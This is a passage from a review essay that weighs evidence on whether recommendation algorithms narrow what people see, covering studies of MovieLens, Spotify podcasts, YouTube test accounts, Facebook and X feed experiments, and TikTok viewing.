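Suppose people who follow recommendations watch 10 topics but would have watched 8 without them, while people who ignore recommendations watch 12. Recommendations added two topics to the followers' viewing, but comparing the two groups gives 10 − 12 = −2, as if recommendations had removed two. The comparison is misleading because the followers had narrower tastes to begin with.

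*Exploring The Filter Bubble* (Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, 2014) reduced this problem by comparing changes over time in users who followed recommendations and users who did not. It used records from MovieLens, a site run by the research group GroupLens where people rate films and get recommendations. It found that recommendations became slightly less varied as people used the site. The films people rated also became less varied, but the drop was smaller among those who followed the recommendations.

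In the GroupLens (2014) study, the researchers discarded each user's first 15 ratings and those from the next three months, then divided the rest into blocks of ten. They compared followers, who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks, with ignorers, who never did, and left out everyone in between. They measured variety with a database of tags describing each film's content.

GroupLens concludes that narrowing is "just the natural state of developing preferences" and that recommendations can counteract it. The first claim is well supported, because the ignorers narrowed without taking any recommendations. The second is less certain, because nobody assigned users to the groups at random. Comparing changes over time removes any fixed difference between the groups, but they could still have been changing differently for reasons other than the recommendations. For example, if followers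 went from 10 topics to 9 while ignorers went from 12 to 9, the followers would have narrowed less, but perhaps only because they had less variety to lose.

Like the donated TikTok histories, these records would miss a sharp early narrowing, because of the discarded months. The study also treats rating a film as watching it, although people can rate films they saw years ago.

Aridor and colleagues explain why people might narrow what they watch even without recommendations. Someone who enjoys a thriller can then predict more confidently whether she will like another one. If she dislikes risk, she will choose a second thriller over a documentary that she might love or hate. A recommendation gives her information about the documentary, which makes her more willing to try it.

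Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) got a different result in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, a simulation based on MovieLens data. They found that prolonged exposure to recommendations substantially reduced variety. Nguyen and colleagues' records show what real people rated, but the simulation rules out unmeasured differences between users in different conditions.

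### Chosen songs and algorithmic songs

Anderson and colleagues compared two kinds of listening by the same person, which avoided comparing different people. Their main dataset covers over 100 million Spotify users and about 70 billion plays in the first 28 days of July 2019. They called listening "organic" if people searched for music, played their own collections or used playlists made by other users. They called it "programmed" if it came from personalised playlists, playlists by Spotify's editors, charts or automatic radio stations.

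For the great majority of paying users, programmed listening (songs the algorithm recommended) was less varied than organic listening (songs they chose themselves). The generalist-specialist score measures this variety, and is higher when a person's songs are more alike. Anderson and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish what caused the difference. People may use recommendations when they want more of the same and choose their own music when they want to explore. If so, programmed listening is less varied because of when people choose it.

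The "programmed" category also includes playlists that aren't personalised. An editor's jazz playlist contains similar songs for everyone who plays it, so its narrowness isn't evidence of a filter bubble. Small samples could also affect the result, because someone who hears only a few programmed songs will tend to look more specialised in that part of her listening.

The researchers then compared users' listening in July 2018 and July 2019. Users whose listening became more varied had shifted towards their own playlists and away from radio, charts and editors' playlists. This may largely follow from the first result, rather than being separate evidence that algorithms narrow listening. Suppose a woman's own choices cover ten genres, while her radio station plays only three of them. If she moves an hour a day from the radio to her own choices, her listening becomes more evenly spread over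 the ten genres, even if neither her tastes nor the station has changed.

Differences between people were also fairly stable. Users' scores correlated at 0.72 from one month to the next and at 0.56 after a year. That makes it risky to attribute one listener being broader than another to their current use of recommendations.

The randomised part of the study measured plays and skips, not variety. For a week, 540,000 users of Spotify's free version heard playlists that ranked songs by popularity, by similarity to the user's taste or by a trained model. Ranking by similarity instead of popularity increased plays by 26% among listeners with narrow tastes and by 10% among those with broad tastes. People with narrow tastes therefore get more out of personalisation, which gives them more reason to use it. A study comparing heavy and light users of recommendations could find that heavy users had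 narrower tastes even if the recommendations had no effect on variety.

### A randomised trial with podcasts

In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) dealt with selection by randomising the recommendations. Their experiment ran on Spotify from 18 April to 2 May 2019, with 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. All saw a row of ten podcasts on the home screen. For one group, a model chose the podcasts from each person's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the most popular podcasts among people of the same age group, gender and country.

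Personalisation increased podcast plays per user by 29%. Among people who played at least one podcast, the entropy of the categories they played was 11.5% lower in the personalised group, which implies about 1.7 effective categories, compared with about 1.9 in the other group. Both groups listened to very few categories, so the experiment shows more about how personalisation affects new podcast listeners than about how it affects established ones.

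The 11.5% fall isn't a clean causal estimate, as Holtz and colleagues explain, because personalisation led 36% more people to try a podcast, so the listeners in the two groups were no longer comparable. Many of the extra listeners may have tried just one podcast, which would lower the average without narrowing anyone's listening. Personalisation instead increased average entropy by 21% when the calculation includes everyone and counts people who played nothing as having zero entropy.

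To get around this, the researchers estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast whichever group they were in. Nobody can identify these people with certainty, so the estimate depends on a statistical model. The estimated fall was 11.3%, almost the same as before. These people also played slightly fewer podcasts under personalisation, which could explain a little of the fall.

The category tags also complicate the measurement. Podcast makers choose their own tags, and the researchers divided each play equally among them, so a person who played a single podcast tagged comedy, educational, family and stories would have an effective number of four categories. If popular podcasts have more tags than those the model picked, some of the measured narrowing would come from the tags. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much.

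Even so, this is the strongest evidence in this group of studies that personalisation can narrow what individuals consume. People in the personalised group were also less like one another, as expected in a filter bubble. The researchers' measure of differences between listeners rose by 6%.

The experiment's effects, including the narrowing, shrank quickly in the eleven weeks after it ended, and some disappeared. Two weeks of personalised suggestions therefore seem to have changed what people played more than what they wanted. But unlike a video feed, which keeps responding to what people watch, the experiment used a row of ten fixed suggestions that disappeared once someone played or followed a podcast, so it couldn't test a feedback loop.

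Other field experiments have produced conflicting results on individual variety. According to Holtz and colleagues, Claussen and colleagues found in 2019 that personalisation reduced it on a news website. Lee and Hosanagar found in the same year that introducing recommendations left it unchanged or increased it. Holtz and colleagues suggest that differences in algorithms, settings and measures explain the conflict. Differences in what the recommendations were compared with may also explain some of it. Claussen's study compared an algorithm with human editors, and the podcast experiment compared one with a list of popular podcasts, so both comparison groups also received suggestions. Introducing recommendations where there were none can show people things they would not otherwise have found, even if the suggestions are narrow.

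### News readers in their first weeks

*How should we measure filter bubbles?* (2023), by Michiels and colleagues, tracks what people were shown instead of what they read. The researchers used records from two western European news websites whose systems recommend articles that similar readers have read. They found that people's recommendations became slightly less varied in topic in the first weeks after they signed up, but found no evidence that they became less varied politically.

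The difficulty with news is that the supply changes every day. If a war breaks out in someone's third week on the site, her recommendations may cover fewer topics for reasons that have nothing to do with her. A regression can separate such influences. In its simplest form, the model is

variety = starting level + *b* × weeks since sign-up + effect of other factors + chance

If *b* is negative after the model accounts for the other factors, recommendations get narrower the longer people have been on the site. People sign up on different dates, so a news event such as a war falls in some users' third week and others' thirtieth. This helps to separate the effect of the news from the effect of time on the site.

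This study was not randomised, and its regression can adjust only for factors the researchers measured. A reader's clicks also affect what the system recommends. The decline could therefore come from readers settling on a few subjects, the system learning those subjects, or both. The timing of the decline is still informative, because the MovieLens study discarded the first three months of each user's record.

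### Copies of real YouTube users

Test accounts can follow recommendations without having tastes of their own, but their starting histories are usually artificial. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) gave test accounts the histories of real people. These came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen recorded between October 2021 and December 2022.

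The main experiment used 125 watch histories of 120 videos each, 32 from people who watched mostly centrist channels and 93 from people who watched far-right ones. For each history, four accounts began by watching the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed only recommendations. One chose the top video in the sidebar, another chose a random one from the sidebar, and the third chose a random one from the homepage. The researchers repeated this two or three times for most histories in early 2023.

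On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the account that copied the real person. The gap was small for centrist users and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that recommendations, if anything, have a moderating effect.

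This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations weren't pushing such viewers toward more extreme videos at that time. It is much weaker evidence about topic variety, which the researchers didn't measure. An account that watched 60 fishing videos would probably count as moderate, although its viewing would be extremely narrow. Moving away from far-right videos is also easy when most of YouTube isn't about politics.

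The real people in the baseline had watched their videos on YouTube and may have found many of them through its recommendations. The researchers subtract the partisanship of the recommendation-only path from that of the real path and call the difference "preference", but some of that difference could reflect what YouTube had recommended to those people earlier.

In a second experiment, accounts copied a far-right viewer for 30 videos and then switched to a centrist viewer's history. After about 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations looked like those of a centrist user. The homepage changed more slowly, and a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90. When accounts had watched 120 far-right videos before the switch, the homepage took longer to adapt, but the sidebar adapted just as quickly as before.

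So YouTube let these accounts leave a political niche fairly quickly once their viewing changed. But the accounts watched months of videos in two or three days, and the researchers couldn't rule out that YouTube would respond differently to viewing at a normal pace.

### Can we divide the blame?

Subtracting one path from another suggests that a feed's narrowness is the sum of a part due to the user and a part due to the algorithm. That may not be possible if the two depend on each other. Suppose two viewers each try two feeds, with these effective numbers of topics shown:

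| Viewer | Popular feed | Personalised feed |
|---|---|---|
| Watches everything | 20 | 20 |
| Watches only fishing videos | 20 | 5 |

The fishing fan's personalised feed has lost 15 of 20 topics because she watches narrowly and the feed responds to what she watches. Giving her the popular feed would restore all 15, and so would her watching everything on the personalised feed. Since either change would be enough, we can't say how much of the loss is due to her and how much to the algorithm. We can still ask what would happen if a platform changed its algorithm while its users stayed the same. That is usually the more useful question, because a platform can change its algorithm much more easily than its users' tastes.

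### How much of this applies to social feeds?

| Study | What was randomised | Period | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Nothing | Rating histories after the first three months | Films recommended and films rated |
| Anderson and colleagues | Nothing in the analysis of variety | July 2018 to July 2019 | Songs played |
| Holtz and colleagues | Personalised or popular suggestions | Two weeks, plus eleven weeks of follow-up | Podcasts played |
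| *How should we measure filter bubbles?* | Nothing | From sign-up onwards | Articles recommended |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | No people; accounts followed fixed rules | 60 videos after 60 of training | Partisanship of videos watched |

Of these studies, only the YouTube one covers a social platform, and it measured partisanship instead of variety. The others cover films, music, podcasts and news. A more recent experiment, by Lee and colleagues in 2026, tested AI answers in a newspaper's search tool, which is also quite different from a social feed.

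Some experiments described earlier do concern social feeds, but each covers only part of the question. Kalimeris and colleagues randomised Facebook's video ranking for three weeks, but changed only how often one kind of video appeared. The most direct evidence that a social feed can narrow topics by itself comes from the TikTok accounts that liked both gaming and food videos. Some of these accounts almost stopped getting one of the two, but a person who missed the food videos could have searched for them.

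The results from films and music could underestimate or overestimate the effect on a short-video feed. Spotify users choose much of their own music, while TikTok users who stay on the "For You" page leave nearly every choice to the algorithm. The feed also gets a new signal every few seconds, so a feedback loop has far more chances to develop. On the other hand, trying an unfamiliar video takes a few seconds, while trying an unfamiliar film can take an evening. A video feed can therefore test unfamiliar material using much less of a viewer's time, and its users have less reason to stick to what they know.

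A better test would randomly assign a platform's users to a personalised feed or a feed of popular videos for at least six months, and record both what the feed showed them and what they watched. It would need to measure variety within each day and over the whole period, because personalisation could make each day's feed narrower but the full six months broader, by finding new interests that a list of popular videos would never reach. Studies covering two weeks of podcasts or 60 YouTube videos are too short to detect that.

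## Do feeds narrow the political content people see?

Feeds change which political posts people see, but they don't consistently push people towards their own side. On Facebook in 2020, the ranking algorithm showed people less political content than a chronological feed would have. On X in 2023, the algorithm promoted conservative posts to Democrats as well as Republicans. Most experiments that changed a feed had little or no measurable effect on people's opinions, although switching on X's algorithm did shift some.

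To answer this question, researchers need to know how much of a feed is political and which sides that part comes from. They need both because a feed can include every party but hardly any politics. Topic counts can't answer the question, because a feed can cover many topics and still show only one party's views.

### How much of a feed is political?

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, measured what American adults saw on Facebook from late June to late September 2020, shortly before a presidential election. Political posts made up 6.9% of the median user's feed, and news made up 6.7%. A typical participant in their later experiment saw 267 posts a day, of which about 18 would be political at that rate.

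The share was even smaller in a German study of TikTok, for which 681 people donated their viewing histories and said how they would vote in the 2025 federal election. Only 3.7% of the videos in the average feed had a political hashtag, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung, which ran the study with a broadcaster and two research institutions. That figure misses political videos without such a hashtag. But most donors said they were very interested in politics, so ordinary users may see less political content. At 3.7%, someone who watches 300 videos a day would still see about 11 with a political hashtag.

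In Germany, supporters of the Left Party, the Greens or the centre-left SPD often saw videos from the other two parties, but rarely from the conservative CDU, the liberal FDP or the far-right AfD. Around 80% of the donors voted for the Greens or the Left Party, so the study can't show whether right-wing feeds are equally one-sided. It also doesn't separate TikTok's choices from the donors' own, because what people saw depended strongly on which accounts they followed. For example, men saw political videos twice as often as women, but they also followed more party accounts.

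### How do researchers tell the sides apart?

Most of these studies judge a source by its audience. Nyhan and colleagues used a Facebook classifier that gave each user a score from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning). A page's score was the average score of the people who followed it or shared its posts. The researchers called sources liberal if they scored 0.4 or below and conservative if they scored 0.6 or above. They could then calculate

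like-minded share = posts from sources on the user's side / all posts shown

Posts from the other side are called cross-cutting.

This method works for billions of posts, but it measures who posted something rather than what it said. A liberal friend's holiday photos count as like-minded for a liberal user, and so does her one post attacking the Democrats. The cut-off between users matters too. Nyhan and colleagues classed everyone above 0.5 as conservative, so a feed of nothing but conservative pages would be entirely like-minded for a user at 0.51 and entirely cross-cutting for one at 0.49. (Leaving out users near the middle didn't change the results of their experiment.)

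A segregation index instead measures how far liberals and conservatives use different sources. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro introduced a common version in 2011. If source *j* gets *c*_j visits from conservatives and *l*_j from liberals, and the totals over all sources are *C* and *L*, then

segregation = Σ_j (*c*_j/*C*) × *c*_j/(*c*_j + *l*_j) − Σ_j (*l*_j/*L*) × *c*_j/(*c*_j + *l*_j)

The first sum is the average conservative share of the audience at the sources a typical conservative visits, and the second is the same average for a typical liberal. Suppose one site gets 80 visits from conservatives and 20 from liberals, and another gets the reverse. The sums are 0.68 and 0.32, so segregation, the difference between them, is 0.36. It would be 0 if both groups divided their visits in the same way, and 1 if they never visited the same site.

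The segregation index depends heavily on what counts as a source. If conservatives watch one YouTube video and liberals watch another, the index is 0 when each website counts as a source, because everyone went to YouTube, and 1 when each video does. Like Anwar and colleagues' ratio, the index can't show on its own how varied any one person's news is.

Entropy has the opposite weakness, because it measures how many sources people use but not those sources' political slant. *Measuring Online Filter Bubbles* (Nikolov, Oliveira and colleagues, 2015) applied it to 106 million clicks from Indiana University's network between 2006 and 2010. In samples with equal numbers of clicks, links on social media led to a narrower range of websites than search engines did. The researchers deliberately ignored slant, so by their measure reading ten liberal newspapers counts as more varied than reading one newspaper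 that prints both sides.

### Facebook's ranking and users' clicks in 2015

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) was an influential early attempt to separate the algorithm's effect from the user's. Using six months of data on 10.1 million American users, the researchers compared the news that people's friends shared, the news that Facebook's ranking placed in their feeds, and the news they clicked on. They measured how much cross-cutting content dropped out at each stage, and found that users' own choices reduced it more than the ranking did.

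Compared with a random selection of the news shared on Facebook, friends, ranking and clicks together cut people's exposure to news that challenges their views by more than 25% for conservatives and nearly 50% for liberals. But as Nikolov and colleagues point out, nobody gets a random selection of news, so much of this drop would probably occur without Facebook.

The study covered only people who stated their politics on their profiles, a small minority of users. It also took their friends as given, although Facebook suggests friends. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later acknowledged that they had overlooked this when they emphasized individual choice. Facebook has changed its ranking several times since then, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

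### What people saw on Facebook in 2020

Academics and Meta staff ran a series of larger studies around the 2020 US election, under an agreement that Meta couldn't block the results. Nyhan and colleagues found that the median user got 50.4% of posts from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. The rest came from sources near the middle. Only 20.6% of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from their own side, and only 32.2% got at least a quarter from the other side.

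A feed that leans towards a user's own political side isn't enough to show a filter bubble. People tend to befriend others who share their politics, so their feeds would lean that way even without personalised ranking.

Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, tested the effect of algorithmic ranking by giving some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. These users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources than those who kept the algorithmic feed. On Facebook, they also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

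According to the experiment's supplementary results, which Messing cites in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Facebook's ranking raised the shares of both like-minded and cross-cutting sources across posts of all kinds. For political posts, however, it reduced exposure to like-minded sources, which is close to the opposite of what the filter bubble theory predicts.

However, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, and Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the experiment didn't account for them. For part of the study, the comparison was with an unusual version of the algorithm, which may have affected the results, especially for untrustworthy sources.

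Another of the 2020 studies, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón and colleagues, 2023), seems to support the filter bubble theory. It used combined data on 208 million American users. Segregation between liberals and conservatives was high in the political news they could have seen, higher in the news their feeds showed them, and highest in the news they engaged with.

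Messing replies that ranking increased segregation only when the researchers counted whole websites. When they counted individual articles, segregation was much higher at every stage, but on average ranking did not change it. Ranking slightly increased segregation for links posted by users and pages, and reduced it for links posted in Facebook groups. Messing used to work for Facebook and the 2023 study revisits his own research, so he has a stake in the question. But his objection is convincing, because it relies on the study's own figures and because websites like YouTube carry material from both sides. González-Bailón and colleagues also warn that counting websites understates segregation.

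Facebook's other algorithms could still narrow the political content people see. The news that people "could have seen" came from friends, pages and groups that Facebook may have suggested to them, and none of these comparisons measures the effect of those suggestions.

### Did the 2020 changes affect what people thought?

Over three months, the chronological feed didn't significantly change people's positions on issues, their dislike of the other party or their political knowledge, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics.

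From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Nyhan and colleagues tested one-sidedness more directly by moving posts from like-minded sources further down the feeds of about half of 23,377 volunteers.

| Source of posts | Usual feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Cross-cutting | 20.7% | 27.9% |

People in the changed group saw 51 fewer like-minded posts on a typical day, but the share of the feed those posts lost went mostly to sources in the middle rather than the other side. They were more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, and less likely to react to each post from the other side. So changing the feed didn't remove people's preference for their own side.

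Participants' opinions hardly changed. The researchers measured eight outcomes, including dislike of the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims, and could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on each. However, for ethical reasons, they only made feeds less one-sided, not more. If a one-sided feed hardens people's views and a more balanced one doesn't soften them again, this experiment would miss the harm.

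### Half an hour of slanted recommendations

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 8,883 people in total, that made recommendations more one-sided on a website built to resemble YouTube. In the first three, each person started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video in the slanted version, compared with two in the balanced version. People spent an average of 23 minutes watching.

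Each slanted list leaned towards the side of the last video watched, so picking an opposing video reversed the slant of the next list. Someone picking at random would therefore have a 75% chance of watching a video from the original side at the first choice, then 63%, 56% and 53% at the next three, an average of 62%. With the balanced lists the chance is always 50%, so the slanted lists would shift a random viewer's choices by only about 12 percentage points.

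The lists affected what people watched. With slanted recommendations, the share of liberal videos people chose rose by 6 points among liberals and fell by 12 points among conservatives. But there were few signs that opinions changed. In the third experiment, views on the minimum wage became more conservative, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.03 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. The other effects on policy opinions weren't statistically significant. In the fourth experiment, people watched fixed sequences of videos, and sequences that became more extreme had no more effect than sequences that didn't.

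The recommendations came from YouTube but didn't use anyone's viewing history, so the experiments test how people respond to slanted lists, not whether YouTube gives people such lists. The accounts that copied real users' histories, described earlier, provide better evidence on whether it does.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by including people who weren't already using the algorithm. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Because 76% had previously used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

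Some participants also installed software that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

For Democrats, the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3%. Their political feed became slightly more varied as measured by the effective number of sides, which rose from 1.2 to 1.4. For Republicans and independents, the conservative share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%, which hardly affects variety. The algorithm therefore moved both groups towards conservative posts, whereas a personalised bubble should move each group towards its own side. However, the algorithm promoted activists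 from each group's own side more strongly, which fits the bubble theory better.

Switching the algorithm on also changed some opinions. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. An index of all these attitudes moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and dislike of the other party didn't change. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

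A likely reason for the difference is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Those who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still reach them in a chronological feed. At the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. The null result from Facebook's chronological feed therefore shows that removing the algorithm for three months didn't undo its effects, but not that the algorithm never had any.

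But the opinion changes occurred among the 1,206 people who had been on the chronological feed, which X users had to choose deliberately. These people may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, which could also explain why switching the algorithmic feed on had different effects from switching it off. The changes seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, and the results may not apply to other platforms or to X after 2023.

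### Are the experiments too short?

If feeds change people's views over years, experiments lasting between 23 minutes and three months could easily miss it. For example, if a feed raised dislike of the other party by 0.01 standard deviations every three months and the increases added up, the total after ten years would be 0.4 standard deviations, which is substantial. But the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could reliably detect on this outcome was 0.019, so a three-month experiment would probably miss it.

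Liu and colleagues respond that short exposures often do change opinions. They reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in *PNAS* and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. In their own experiments, the side taken by the first video also had some effect on moderates' views. These findings are a good defence against the claim that 23 minutes is too short to detect anything, but they aren't evidence about effects that build up over years.

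Small reactions don't necessarily build up, however. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users how they felt after reading individual tweets. Compared with tweets from a chronological feed, tweets picked by the algorithm made people feel better about their own political side and worse about the other. If such reactions lasted and added up, Guess and colleagues might have found less hostility among people who spent three months without Facebook's algorithm, but they didn't.

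A longer experiment also found only a small effect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They tested five alternative algorithms, which, for example, promoted posts that appeal to both parties or added news from varied outlets. On average, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. An earlier experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues reduced that gap by 2.1 points in ten days. Comparing the two results gives no sign that effects keep growing over six months, though the experiments changed feeds in different ways.

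This experiment replaced political content or changed its tone, but it didn't compare personalised feeds with unpersonalised ones, so it doesn't directly test for filter bubbles. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so it didn't affect what people saw on their phones. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey.

Observational records can cover much longer periods, but they make it harder to identify causes. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examines three changes to Facebook's ranking, made in June 2016, January 2018 and January 2021. For each change, the paper uses a statistical model and data from the period before it to predict how much political content people would have seen without the change, then compares the prediction with how much they saw over the next one, two, three and four years.

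Everyone's feed changed at once, so there is no comparison group of users who kept the old ranking. The prediction also becomes less reliable as other things happen. A presidential election came five months after the 2016 change, and the 2018 change fell entirely within the four years after the 2016 one.

The paper also shows why the amount of political content matters as well as its share. The 2018 update filtered out many non-political posts from pages, and the amount of political content barely changed afterwards. Removing those posts would make politics a larger share of the feed without anyone seeing more of it.

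### Does ranking change what people post?

Even a very long experiment on individual users would miss a possible effect of feeds on what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking what spreads, and that this gradually changes what is available for everyone to see. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes a similar process, in which people repeat whatever the algorithm rewards because they want attention and status.

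Suppose a platform's ranking favours angry posts, and politicians respond by writing more of them. A researcher then moves half of a group of users to a chronological feed. Both halves still see posts from the same politicians, who have already become angrier. The experiment measures

effect = outcome(ranked feed, posts written for ranking) − outcome(chronological feed, posts written for ranking)

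But to find the full effect of ranking, we would need to replace the second term with outcome(chronological feed, posts written for a chronological feed). The experiment can't measure that term, because moving a few thousand users to a different feed gives politicians almost no reason to write differently. Milli and colleagues make the same point about the 2020 experiment on chronological feeds.

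When a feed ranks existing posts by popularity, what some users consume can also affect what others see. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) finds that when ranking gives more weight to engagement and personalisation, the content that people with extreme views consume becomes more popular. That content then becomes more visible to less extreme users, who consume more of it.

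Clementson's argument is a good reason not to treat null results from individual users as proof that ranking is harmless. But it doesn't establish how large the effect on posts is, or that it is always harmful. Stray and colleagues expect their algorithms to reduce hostility more if a whole platform adopted them, partly because creators would have an incentive to write less divisive posts. To measure such effects, researchers would need to change the ranking for whole communities that mostly read one another's posts, and track what people write as well as what they see.

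An effect on what people post also isn't necessarily a filter bubble. If ranking makes everyone's political posts angrier, liberals and conservatives may both see worse posts without seeing a narrower range of them.

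## When does a narrow session matter, and does added variety help?

A narrow session matters most when its content can hurt someone straight away, as a run of dieting or self-harm videos might. An evening of cooking videos does no such harm and may be what the viewer wanted. Other harms, such as missing out on new interests, take months to build up, so one narrow evening is hardly evidence of them. A few experiments have tested whether people respond better to familiar or unfamiliar recommendations, but these experiments lasted only a few days and had mixed results.

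### Harm in one evening

Suppose a teenager sees 40 dieting videos in one evening. If she watches 332 videos a day, the average for the TikTok donors, she will see about 60,000 in half a year. The 40 dieting videos would be less than 0.1% of them, so a measure of variety over the half-year would miss that evening.

A feed can shift quickly towards one topic. Kaplan and colleagues had TikTok accounts search for fitness videos, watch 25 of them, and then watch every fitness video that came up in the feed. Fitness made up 38% of the next 200 videos, compared with 1.5% for accounts that skipped everything. Getting through 200 videos takes between an hour and an hour and a half at the pace of the ten-minute sessions that Masood and colleagues recorded. Many fitness videos are harmless, but Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier research in which harmful fitness and dieting content worsened people's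 body image.

The evidence on self-harm is more alarming but harder to interpret. Two Amnesty International studies, summarised in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026), found that TikTok's feed can draw children who engage with mental health videos towards depressive and suicidal ones. Young people and bereaved parents also told Amnesty that the feed had made teenagers' depression and self-harm worse. But a teenager may look for sad videos because she is already depressed, so testimony alone can't establish how much the feed contributed to her depression or self-harm.

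For this kind of harm, it would be more useful to count the worrying videos and record how close together they come than to measure variety by calculating entropy. Forty dieting videos scattered among 300 others might be as bad for the teenager as forty in a row, and none of these studies tests whether they are. Topic labels can also hide the problem, because a feed of break-up songs, lonely pensioners and dying pets covers three topics even though all of it is sad.

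### Harm over months

A user loses very little if her feed offers no new hobby tonight, but she may lose a lot if that continues all year. The best evidence that this could happen comes from the test accounts that liked both gaming and food videos. Some of them almost stopped getting one of the two. The accounts ran for only a week, so they are evidence that a feed can drop an interest, but not that it would do so for months. The TikTok donors' viewing was broad over half a year, so this is less of a worry for a typical user.

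One-sided knowledge should also build up slowly, because people learn about most issues from many posts over a long time. There is little evidence of such harm. Three months without Facebook's ranking algorithm did not significantly change what people knew about politics, though three months may be too short to show an effect.

### When people want more of the same

Someone planning a dinner party may want two hours of cooking videos, and a feed that kept interrupting them with football would be less useful to her. An experiment in *WATCHLENS* (Kim and Lee, 2026) suggests that people often stay with one kind of video when a site makes it easy.

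Thirty university students used a TikTok-like website for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. The site had 1,000 popular short videos in five categories, and students had to click on the video they wanted next instead of swiping. The main feed always drew evenly from all five categories. For two days, the list of recommendations beside each video contained only videos from the same category as the one playing, and for the other two days it drew evenly from all five. Half the students had the varied lists first.

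| Median across students | Varied lists | Same-category lists |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on a video | 34 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Watch time per session | 11.7 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Videos per session | 23 | 25 |
| Runs of viewing that ended after one video | 51% | 34% |

All four differences were statistically significant. Watch time per session rose by 54%, while the number of videos rose by only 9%, so most of the extra time came from watching each video for longer. Students went back to the main feed after 31% of videos with varied lists and 25% with same-category lists. They left the site after roughly 3% of videos with either type of list.

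These results don't show that same-category lists trap people. A student who likes only one of the five categories gets five times as many suitable suggestions from a same-category list, so she may have stayed longer because she was enjoying herself more. Kim and Lee report no satisfaction ratings to test this. Longer sessions may not mean more viewing overall, because students had to use the site for 20 minutes a day and could have reached that total in fewer sittings. The results also combine the two orders, so they don't show whether two days of same-category lists changed what students chose afterwards.

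### Do people prefer something different?

In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, people watched their own TikTok feeds for ten minutes and rated the quality of the content from 1 to 7. The researchers used Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare each session's mix of topic clusters with the person's viewing history. Sessions that differed more from that history got slightly higher ratings (p = 0.02), and the paper concludes that novelty can improve how people see their feeds.

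The link is weak. If the analysis included all 68 participants, that p-value corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, so novelty would account for about 8% of the variation in ratings. The study also did not assign people to familiar or unfamiliar sessions.

Causation could also run the other way, with enjoyment making a session look more novel even if the feed's mix hasn't changed. People who enjoy their videos tend to watch each one for longer, so they see fewer in ten minutes, and small samples inflate the divergence. If a feed drew evenly from all 100 clusters, the divergence from a long history would average about 0.64 bits for a session of 20 videos and 0.47 bits for one of 40.

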